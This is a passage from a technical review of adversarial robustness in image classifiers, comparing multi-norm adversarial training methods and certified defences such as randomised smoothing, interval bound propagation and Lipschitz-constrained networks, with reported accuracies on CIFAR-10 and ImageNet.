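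Talluri screens models for gradient masking before attacking them, partly by flagging those with a large average gradient. That check would probably miss the problem on MNIST, where PGD failed because the gradients it needed were zero. Talluri's software also compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, which would be a better way to find it.

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. The highest robust accuracies at the standard budgets were 67.9% in L-infinity, 77.1% in L2 and 51.7% in L1, each from a different model trained against that norm. Higher results have been reported at least for L-infinity, where Talluri lists leaderboard accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7% as of March 2026. The 71.1% figure is uncertain because Talluri attributes it to Pang and colleagues, and the model of theirs that Scionis and colleagues tested scored 62.6%, though that may have been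 a different version.

None of the three leading models, one for each norm, came close to leading in all three. The L-infinity leader scored 67.9% under L-infinity and 70.1% under L2, but only 9.5% under L1. The L2 leader scored about 44% under each of the other two norms, and the L1 leader scored 62.2% under L2 and 35.7% under L-infinity.

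## Training one image classifier against several norms

The CIFAR-10 models that are most robust in each norm do much worse in at least one other norm, so a developer who expects attacks in several norms has to train against them together, usually through adversarial training. Methods differ mainly in how they combine the attacks, which affects both robustness and training time.

### Average and worst-case training

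Let $S_p$ be the set of perturbations within the budget for norm $p$, and $n$ the number of norms. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives in 2019. In average training, the developer attacks each image in every norm and minimises the mean of the resulting losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\max_{\delta \in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In worst-case training, the developer runs the same attacks but trains only on the one that does the most damage to each image:

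$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\,\max_{\delta \in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Suppose a two-class network has a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 on an image under an L-infinity attack and 1.0 under an L1 attack, while another has a loss of 0.6 under both. A loss below about 0.69 means the answer is correct, so the first network fails under L1 and the second resists both attacks. The first network has the lower average loss (0.55 against 0.6), but the second has the lower worst-case loss (0.6 against 1.0). Training on the worst-case loss therefore matches union accuracy more closely than training on the average.

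Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several types of perturbation usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each type alone. On CIFAR-10, their network trained only against L-infinity attacks was 71.0% accurate under those attacks, and their network trained only against L1 attacks was 66.2% accurate under those. With the same perturbation budgets, a network trained on the worst-case perturbation of each image classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, and one trained on the average loss over the two types classified 59.4% correctly.

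A network that matched both specialists could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and would reach that only if the two attacks succeeded on largely the same images. The attacks on the worst-case network mostly did succeed on the same images, with only 6% of images withstanding one attack but not the other. Its accuracy averaged 64.1% over the two norms.

The loss in robust accuracy was larger on MNIST. With budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, training against all three norms gave only about 50% robust accuracy, roughly 20 points below what a network trained only against L2 attacks achieved under those attacks. This was partly because the networks again learned thresholds that masked their gradients.

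### Choosing a norm at every step

In worst-case training, each attack runs separately and the developer compares only the end results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that this leaves each attack unaware of the perturbations that the other norms allow. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), compares the norms at every step of a single attack:

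$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_p}\left(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\right), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \underset{\delta_p^{t+1}}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta, x+\delta_p^{t+1}, y).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once at the current perturbation $\delta^t$ and uses it to try a step $v_p$ for each norm. The L-infinity and L2 steps are the same as in PGD, and the L1 step changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients. The attacker projects each candidate onto the ball for its norm, keeps the one with the highest loss, and continues from there. The attack can therefore begin with an L1 step and switch to L-infinity later.

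Maini and colleagues reported that MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy on MNIST, at the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh's, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6%. If PGD always found the worst perturbation in each ball, ordinary worst-case training would already be optimal and MSD would add nothing. The large gains therefore suggest that imperfect attacks had limited earlier training.

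### Training only on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein reduced the cost by leaving out L2. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), relies on the convex-hull theorem, by which a linear classifier that resists L1 and L-infinity attacks also resists L2 attacks up to a certain radius. For each batch of images, the developer runs either an L1 or an L-infinity attack. When fine-tuning an existing network, the developer picks norm $p$ with probability

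$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_\infty},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_p$ is the network's recent error rate under that attack. With error rates of 90% under L1 and 50% under L-infinity, 64% of the next batches would be L1 batches.

One pass through the training images (an epoch) took 160 seconds with E-AT, compared with 151 for ordinary L-infinity training, 306 for MSD and 466 for worst-case training. Croce and Hein also trained the same small ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with each method. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and used two versions of AutoPGD as the attacks. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

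| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst case | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
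| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

All the multi-norm methods roughly double the union accuracy of the best single-norm network. Worst-case training has about four points higher union accuracy than average training, but about four points lower clean accuracy. MSD does no better than worst-case training here, so its earlier advantage on CIFAR-10 may have depended on how the first experiments ran the competing methods.

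L-infinity attacks largely determine union accuracy at these budgets. The worst-case network scores 45.7% under L-infinity and 44.0% in the union, so at most 1.7% of images withstand the L-infinity attack but are misclassified under an attack in another norm. The network's L1 accuracy is 11 points below that of a network trained only against L1, but this hardly affects its union accuracy.

E-AT also works quickly on large networks. Croce and Hein used it to fine-tune an L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs. The network's L1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

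### Keeping robustness in one norm while adding another

The drop in L-infinity accuracy is the problem that Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, set out to reduce. They found that a single epoch of L1 fine-tuning removed much of a network's L-infinity robustness. In their method, the developer attacks each image in both norms and adds a penalty to the worst-case loss:

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

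The penalty $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the L1 and L-infinity versions of an image. This encourages the network to classify the L1 version correctly too.

Jiang and Singh say they choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes. At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, this rule would select L-infinity and L2, because the L1 ball has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius 0.29, well below the L2 budget of 0.5. Pairing L-infinity with L1 still makes sense, because L-infinity training gives so little L1 robustness.

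When training from scratch, RAMP also uses updates from clean images. In every epoch, it computes one update from clean images and another from adversarial images, both starting from the same network. For each layer, it discards the clean update if it points in an opposing direction to the adversarial one, and otherwise scales it by how closely the two align. The final update gives equal weight to the adversarial update and whatever remains of the clean one.

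Jiang and Singh evaluated RAMP with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of AutoPGD and one gradient-free method. At the standard budgets, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy. Worst-case training reached 44.0% union accuracy, and the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Fine-tuning the WideResNet-70-16 with RAMP gave 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 51.6% when they ran E-AT on it.

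On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1, the image transformer XCiT-S scored 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, while a ResNet-50 scored 20.9% and 17.8%. Croce and Hein's own E-AT runs, with the same starting networks and budgets, had scored 26.7% for XCiT-S and 21.7% for the ResNet-50. RAMP's advantage on ImageNet is therefore uncertain, and for the ResNet-50 it disappears if one uses the earlier E-AT figure.

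RAMP has a clearer advantage over E-AT when L2 attacks are the strongest. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget raised to 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had a union accuracy of 37.1% with RAMP, 35.6% with worst-case training and 25.5% with E-AT. The convex-hull theorem guarantees an L2 radius of only about 0.61 at these L1 and L-infinity budgets, so E-AT was tested outside the conditions Croce and Hein designed it for.

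### Weight statistics and expert networks

Some newer work changes the network's weights or architecture instead of the way the attacks are combined. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, start from a bound on how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones:

$$\text{expected robust error} \le \text{robust error on the training set} + \Omega.$$

The term $\Omega$ depends partly on correlations between the network's weights. Jin and colleagues add a penalty to existing training methods, including RAMP, to reduce these correlations, and they estimate it from the activity of each layer. They report that the penalty improves robustness and generalisation. The bound gives only indirect support for using the penalty in multi-norm training, because it covers L2 perturbations and lowering the bound does not ensure a lower error.

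Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep several sets of weights in one network. They train one network against L1 and another against L-infinity, then join them with a curve through the space of possible weights:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two trained networks, and every $t$ between 0 and 1 gives another network. Zhang and Wang adjust $\omega$ so that the networks along the curve resist MSD attacks. Networks near each end do best in that end's norm, while L2 accuracy peaks in between. From the curve, Zhang and Wang pick one specialist network for clean images and one for each norm. They copy each specialist's weights in the three layers that matter most for robustness, and the specialists share all the other layers. In each of the three layers, a small router selects one specialist's set of weights, called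 an expert, for each input.

The table below gives accuracies under AutoAttack. The L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 for ImageNet-100. ERMC is an earlier method that also connects robust networks with a curve.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | L-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
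| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

An attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an L-infinity attack that steers inputs to the L1 expert and makes that expert fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. If these figures describe the whole network at the same L-infinity budget, its true union accuracy cannot exceed them. On CIFAR-100, the network would then no longer outperform either of the older methods, which have no router to attack.

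The risk grows as the experts become more specialised. Zhang and Wang normally exclude any network on the curve whose accuracy in its worst norm is more than two points below the best available. Relaxing this limit to ten points raised ImageNet-100 accuracy under ordinary L-infinity attacks to 47.53%, but lowered accuracy under the router attack to 15.67%.

### Interference between attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, train against 21 attacks: L-infinity, L2, L1 and 18 others, such as blur, fog and elastic distortion. Their published interference matrix covers 11 of these. They fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against one attack after another, for three epochs each, and measured how each stage changed its accuracy under all 11. The changes add up to −0.355, which means accuracy fell by an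 average of about three percentage points per attack over the whole sequence.

L-infinity training improved accuracy against L2 perturbations, but L2 training reduced accuracy against L-infinity perturbations. The network began with L-infinity robustness that it could lose, so this result does not necessarily mean that L2 training is worse for robustness in other norms.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to parameter drift, in which a long run of training against one attack moves the weights too far from values that resist the others. Their comparison of training methods supports this. When they alternated frequently among all 21 attacks, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, weighted towards the three norms, rose from 33.5% to between 51% and 52%. This held whether they chose attacks at random, in a fixed order or according to which had recently helped most. Running every attack on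 every batch gave similar accuracy but took about 20 times as long. These averages don't measure how many images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

### Conflict, limited capacity or imperfect training

If one network matches the specialists, the norms conflict little at those budgets, but a shortfall does not prove that they conflict, because better training might close the gap. Jiang and Singh came close to matching the specialists on CIFAR-10 when they lowered the L-infinity budget to 2/255 and kept the L1 and L2 budgets at their standard values. Their ResNet-18 had a union accuracy of 59.1%, almost the same as the 59.5% that Croce and Hein's L1 specialist scored under L1 attacks alone. At the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best union accuracy for this architecture is 3.5 points below the L-infinity specialist's accuracy. Any conflict therefore depends heavily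 on the budgets, as it does in the theoretical examples.

Tramèr and Boneh found that their multi-norm CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The networks therefore had enough capacity to fit those images under the attacks used in training, but failed to generalise to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised images because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. If so, the norms would still conflict, and the conflict would limit what a network can learn from a given amount of data.

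More training images do help. In Croce and Hein's experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 extra images had a higher union accuracy after E-AT than the larger WideResNet-34-20 without them. Yet the gap to the L-infinity specialist was also wider:

| Network | L-infinity accuracy before E-AT | Union accuracy after E-AT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 43.4% | 7.5 points |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 46.2% | 10.4 points |
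| WideResNet-28-10, extra images | 62.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 points |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra images | 65.6% | 51.2% | 14.4 points |

The gap is widest in the largest network, where it exceeds the usual drop in accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh reported in 2019. If limited capacity were the main cause, the gap should shrink as networks get larger. Three epochs may be too few to retrain a large network already trained against L-infinity, and RAMP's higher union accuracy narrows the last gap to about 12 points. A better test would be to train large networks from scratch on the same data, some against one norm and others against all three.

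Zhang and Wang give the most direct evidence that capacity matters. Increasing the number of layers with separate experts from three to five raised union accuracy from 18.23% to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.65% to 42.93% on ImageNet-100, while seven layers did slightly worse than five. Clean accuracy also rose with five layers, so the extra weights may have made the network better overall without easing any conflict between norms.

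## Certified guarantees and the norm they hold in

The robust accuracies reported so far depend on which attacks the evaluators tried, whereas a certificate holds against any attack within its radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. The proof method largely determines which norm that radius is measured in.

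### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ picks most often. If $f$ picks class A for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then $g$ returns A everywhere within an L2 distance of

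$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of 97.7% gives a radius of 0.5, and a vote of 99% gives 0.58.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, with L2 length $r$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud, and the copies of $x + \delta$ form the same cloud moved by $r$. All we know about $f$ is that it labels a share $p$ of the original cloud as A. In the worst case, the remaining share $1-p$ lies as far as possible in the direction of the shift, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. That boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by $r$, so the share still labelled A is

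$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as $r < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The density of the noise depends only on the distance from its centre, so a perturbation $\delta$ of a given length has the same worst-case effect in every direction, and the certified region is a sphere. If the noise were stronger in some coordinates than in others, the region would be an ellipsoid. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote alone cannot certify a larger region than the sphere, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same vote whose smoothed prediction would change.

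The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has an L2 norm of about 14. But only the noise's component along $\delta$ matters for the proof, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.25 regardless of the number of dimensions.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Sampling also limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, because the bound on $p$ stays just below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

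A larger $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii, but the base classifier has to classify noisier images. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. The best certified accuracies were 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.0.

### Converting the radius to L-infinity

An L2 ball of radius $R$ contains every perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most $R/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ therefore turns any L2 certificate into an L-infinity one. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes about 2.3/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 becomes about 0.66/255. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot change by less than one step of 1/255, so this converted certificate covers nothing except the original image. (The L2 certificate itself still covers larger changes to a few pixels.)

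Converting an L-infinity budget to an L2 radius sacrifices much less certified accuracy when the attacker can alter only a few coordinates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to network traffic records, where the attacker can alter about 14 numerical features. Covering an L-infinity budget of 0.05 requires an L2 radius of 0.187. On one dataset, certified accuracy was 76.2% at an L2 radius of 0.05 and 69.4% at 0.187.

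Changing the noise used in smoothing can change which norm is certified directly. Laplace noise, for instance, gives L1 certificates. For L-infinity, however, the leading smoothing approach is still to convert a Gaussian L2 certificate, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which credits the result to Yang and colleagues.

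### Why other noise does not help much

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a limit for every noise distribution. Suppose the noise guarantees an L-infinity radius of $\varepsilon$ for all base classifiers, whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than a share $\gamma$ of the vote. Then its expected energy must satisfy

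$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

Dividing by $d$ gives the average energy per coordinate, which must grow in proportion to $d$. For an L2 radius, the same argument gives a bound that does not grow with $d$.

The proof starts from the requirement that the guarantee hold for every base classifier. If some test could reliably tell the noise from a shifted copy, one could use that test as the base classifier, and the shift would change the smoothed prediction. So the noise must be hard to distinguish from a copy shifted by any perturbation in the L-infinity ball. Along a single direction, the noise must be spread out at least roughly as widely as the size of the shift.

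The longest shifts in the L-infinity ball run to its corners and have an L2 length of $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. Many of these shifts are at right angles to one another, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are in two dimensions. Blum and colleagues construct at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular shifts (setting some coordinates to zero if $d$ is not a power of two), each with an L2 length of at least $\sqrt{d/2}\,\varepsilon$. The noise must have energy of order $d\varepsilon^2$ along each of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, these energies add up to a total of order $d^2\varepsilon^2$.

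Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost optimal. This is true of how the required noise grows with $d$, so no other noise distribution can have an advantage that keeps growing with $d$. But the theorem does not exclude a much better distribution at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 and a lead of half the votes, their bound requires root-mean-square noise of only 0.087 per colour value at that size. Gaussian smoothing would need 2.58, about 30 times as much.

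Increasing an image's resolution doesn't always shrink its L-infinity certificate. Doubling the width and height doubles $\sqrt{d}$, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so a classifier can tolerate twice the $\sigma$. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 and 64 pixels square, raised $\sigma$ in proportion and obtained similar certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius. They present this as support for their theorem, but it seems better evidence for the effect of averaging, since they calculated the radii by dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. The $\sqrt{d}$ barrier matters most when the extra coordinates carry new detail that averaging would destroy.

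There are also several ways around the theorem. It covers only guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a proof that uses more information about a particular network could do better. Blum and colleagues suggest smoothing in a space with fewer dimensions, which later researchers tried, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Certification also remains feasible at small radii. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, more than any competing method they listed. The theorem does not apply to methods that certify a network without adding noise.

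### Carrying a box through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits L-infinity because an L-infinity ball is already a box, with a separate range for each coordinate. The method calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie within $r$ of a centre $c$ in each coordinate, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

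Take an input of $(0.6, 0.4)$ and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Let the network have two neurons,

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1,$$

and let the correct class's lead over the other class be $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 0.1$. On the clean input, $s$ is 0.3. IBP gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
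| $z_1$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $z_2$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $s$ | −0.1 | 0.5 |

IBP's lower bound on $s$ is −0.1, so IBP cannot certify this input. Yet no attack within the budget can succeed, because the true minimum of $s$ is 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest $z_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.5$, with the largest $z_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.7$. IBP does not track how the neurons depend on one another, and the resulting error usually grows with each layer.

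A more precise verifier can split the problem into cases. If $z_2$ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and $s$ is at least 0.1. If $z_2$ is positive, the ReLU has no effect and $s$ simplifies to $1.1 - 2x_2$, which is again at least 0.1. Together, the two cases certify the input. Branch-and-bound verification works this way. It can in principle decide whether any input can be certified, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

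Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. In IBP training, they minimise the loss at the worst scores within IBP's ranges. This is an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss that one attack did cause. The best recent methods combine them. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network with ordinary adversarial training. They then train a student network to match the teacher's predictions under attack while also keeping its IBP loss low. The results on CIFAR-10, with the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and student, show both the benefit and the cost:

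| Network | L-infinity budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The figure of about 0% comes from a small test in which the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Still, becoming verifiable reduces the student's clean accuracy by 20 points at 8/255.

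Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives loose bounds for L2 perturbations because it encloses the possible inputs in a box. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius 0.5 allows every pixel to change by 0.5 at once, which is an L-infinity budget of about 127/255. IBP can avoid this box by calculating the range of each first-layer neuron exactly, using the L2 norm of its weights. But the layer's possible outputs together form an ellipsoid, and a box around it again includes many combinations that no L2 perturbation can produce.

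### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another approach is to design the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. A function's Lipschitz constant, in a given norm, is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. If the correct class leads by $s(x)$ and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, then no perturbation smaller than $s(x)/K$ can change the prediction. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on $K$, but in an ordinary network this bound is usually far too high, because successive layers need not stretch the same directions most.

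Orthogonal layers solve this problem for L2. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and leaves all L2 distances unchanged, so a stack of such layers has an L2 Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The same matrices are poorly suited to L-infinity, because a single layer with $n$ coordinates can stretch L-infinity distances by up to $\sqrt{n}$. For example, rotating the perturbation $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41\varepsilon, 0)$, which has the same L2 norm but a larger L-infinity norm.

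L-infinity-distance networks use a different kind of neuron:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

An L-infinity distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between any input coordinate and its stored value, plus a constant. If no coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the output cannot change by more than $\varepsilon$. The same bound holds for any stack of these neurons, so a prediction is safe whenever its score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. SortNet, a related design by Zhang and colleagues, sorts the absolute differences and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.4%), but at 2/255 it reaches 56.9%, below the 65.1% of their own student network.

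For L2, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scale orthogonal networks up to two billion parameters. They adjust the matrices during training in a way that keeps them orthogonal, which avoids much of the computation that earlier methods needed. They also had to replace the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves L2 distances only if it does nothing more than shift the image and possibly flip its sign. So their network shifts some channels by one position and lets the orthogonal matrices mix them. Its best certified accuracies are:

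| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network also trained on synthetic images. All these figures are higher than those of the earlier Lipschitz networks in the comparison. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, however, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019. Smoothing can use any base classifier, which helps on difficult datasets. But its guarantee is statistical, and each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network. Hu and colleagues note that most researchers have therefore tested smoothing on at most 1,000 images.

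The budgets behind the 81.7% in L2 and the 40.4% in L-infinity are very different, so the two figures do not show that L2 is much easier to certify. Covering an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, more than four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. The gap between the methods is modest at small budgets. The L2 radius of 108/255 converts to an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255, so Hu and colleagues' network certifies 55.8% of images there, about nine points below the best specialised result at 2/255.

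### Certificates for several norms

A certificate in one norm gives only weak guarantees in other norms, obtained by converting the radius. Croce and Hein tested this in 2019 with networks trained for certification in either L2 or L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L-infinity, the best of these networks was certifiably robust in all three norms at once on only 2% of images.

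Croce and Hein's alternative uses the convex-hull theorem. A ReLU network is linear within a region around each input, so they added a training penalty that pushes both the edges of this region and the decision boundary away from each training image, in L1 and L-infinity distance. The L2 guarantee follows from the theorem. They could certify the resulting network as robust in all three norms on 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images, and its clean accuracy was 53.0%. An adversarially trained network did better under attack, correctly classifying 42.9% of images under every attack they tried, but they could not certify it as robust on any of them.

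On German traffic signs, Croce and Hein's network had a certified union accuracy of 47.6%, while nine of the ten other networks scored at most 42.4% under attack. Attacks can only overestimate robustness, so those nine are less robust on these test images, and stronger attacks could not reverse that result. The tenth network, which was adversarially trained in all three norms, scored 54.8% under attack, so the certificate does not establish which of the two is more robust.

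Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to multi-norm certified training. They call their method, CURE, the first deterministic framework of its kind, though Croce and Hein's certificates were also deterministic. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, a network trained for L-infinity certification had 6.0% certified L2 accuracy, and one trained for L2 had 0% certified L-infinity accuracy.

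Boxes fit L2 balls poorly, so CURE searches for a damaging point inside a slightly smaller L2 ball and propagates a small box around that point. Jiang and colleagues combine the resulting L2 training loss with the L-infinity loss by taking a weighted sum, using only the larger loss for each image, or splitting each batch at random between the norms. They also add a penalty, similar to the one in RAMP, for differences between the network's score ranges in the two norms on images it can already certify.

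CURE raises certified union accuracy, but the size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is unclear. The abstract gives 25.8% as the accuracy reached, while the list of contributions gives it as the improvement over earlier training. Multi-norm adversarial training achieves union accuracies of over 40% under attack at the same L-infinity and L2 budgets, even with L1 attacks included. CURE's certified accuracy would be well below that on either reading.

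The 6.0% figure may also exaggerate the conflict between norms. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 kept 59.7% accuracy under L2 attacks of the same size. The networks and training methods differ, but some of the gap probably arises because IBP is a poor way to verify L2 robustness.

### The gap between certified and measured accuracy

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For Melis and colleagues' student network at 8/255, these are 35.8% and 36.7%, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. For the teacher, they are about 0% and 42.0%. The teacher may be more robust than the student, but nobody can prove it with current verifiers. Low certified accuracy indicates vulnerability only if the verifier is known to be tight for that network, or if attacks also succeed.

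Changing the norm widens the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results for BRONet, another orthogonal network with L2 certificates. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 42.5% of images at an L2 radius of 108/255, and hence at an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255. Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 2/255, it scores 68.8%. Most of the 26-point difference is probably slack in the proof, since the L2 ball includes many perturbations that an L-infinity attacker cannot use. At 8/255, however, BRONet scores only 21.0% under attack, while networks trained with IBP can certify about 35%, so the L2 network is less robust to large L-infinity perturbations.

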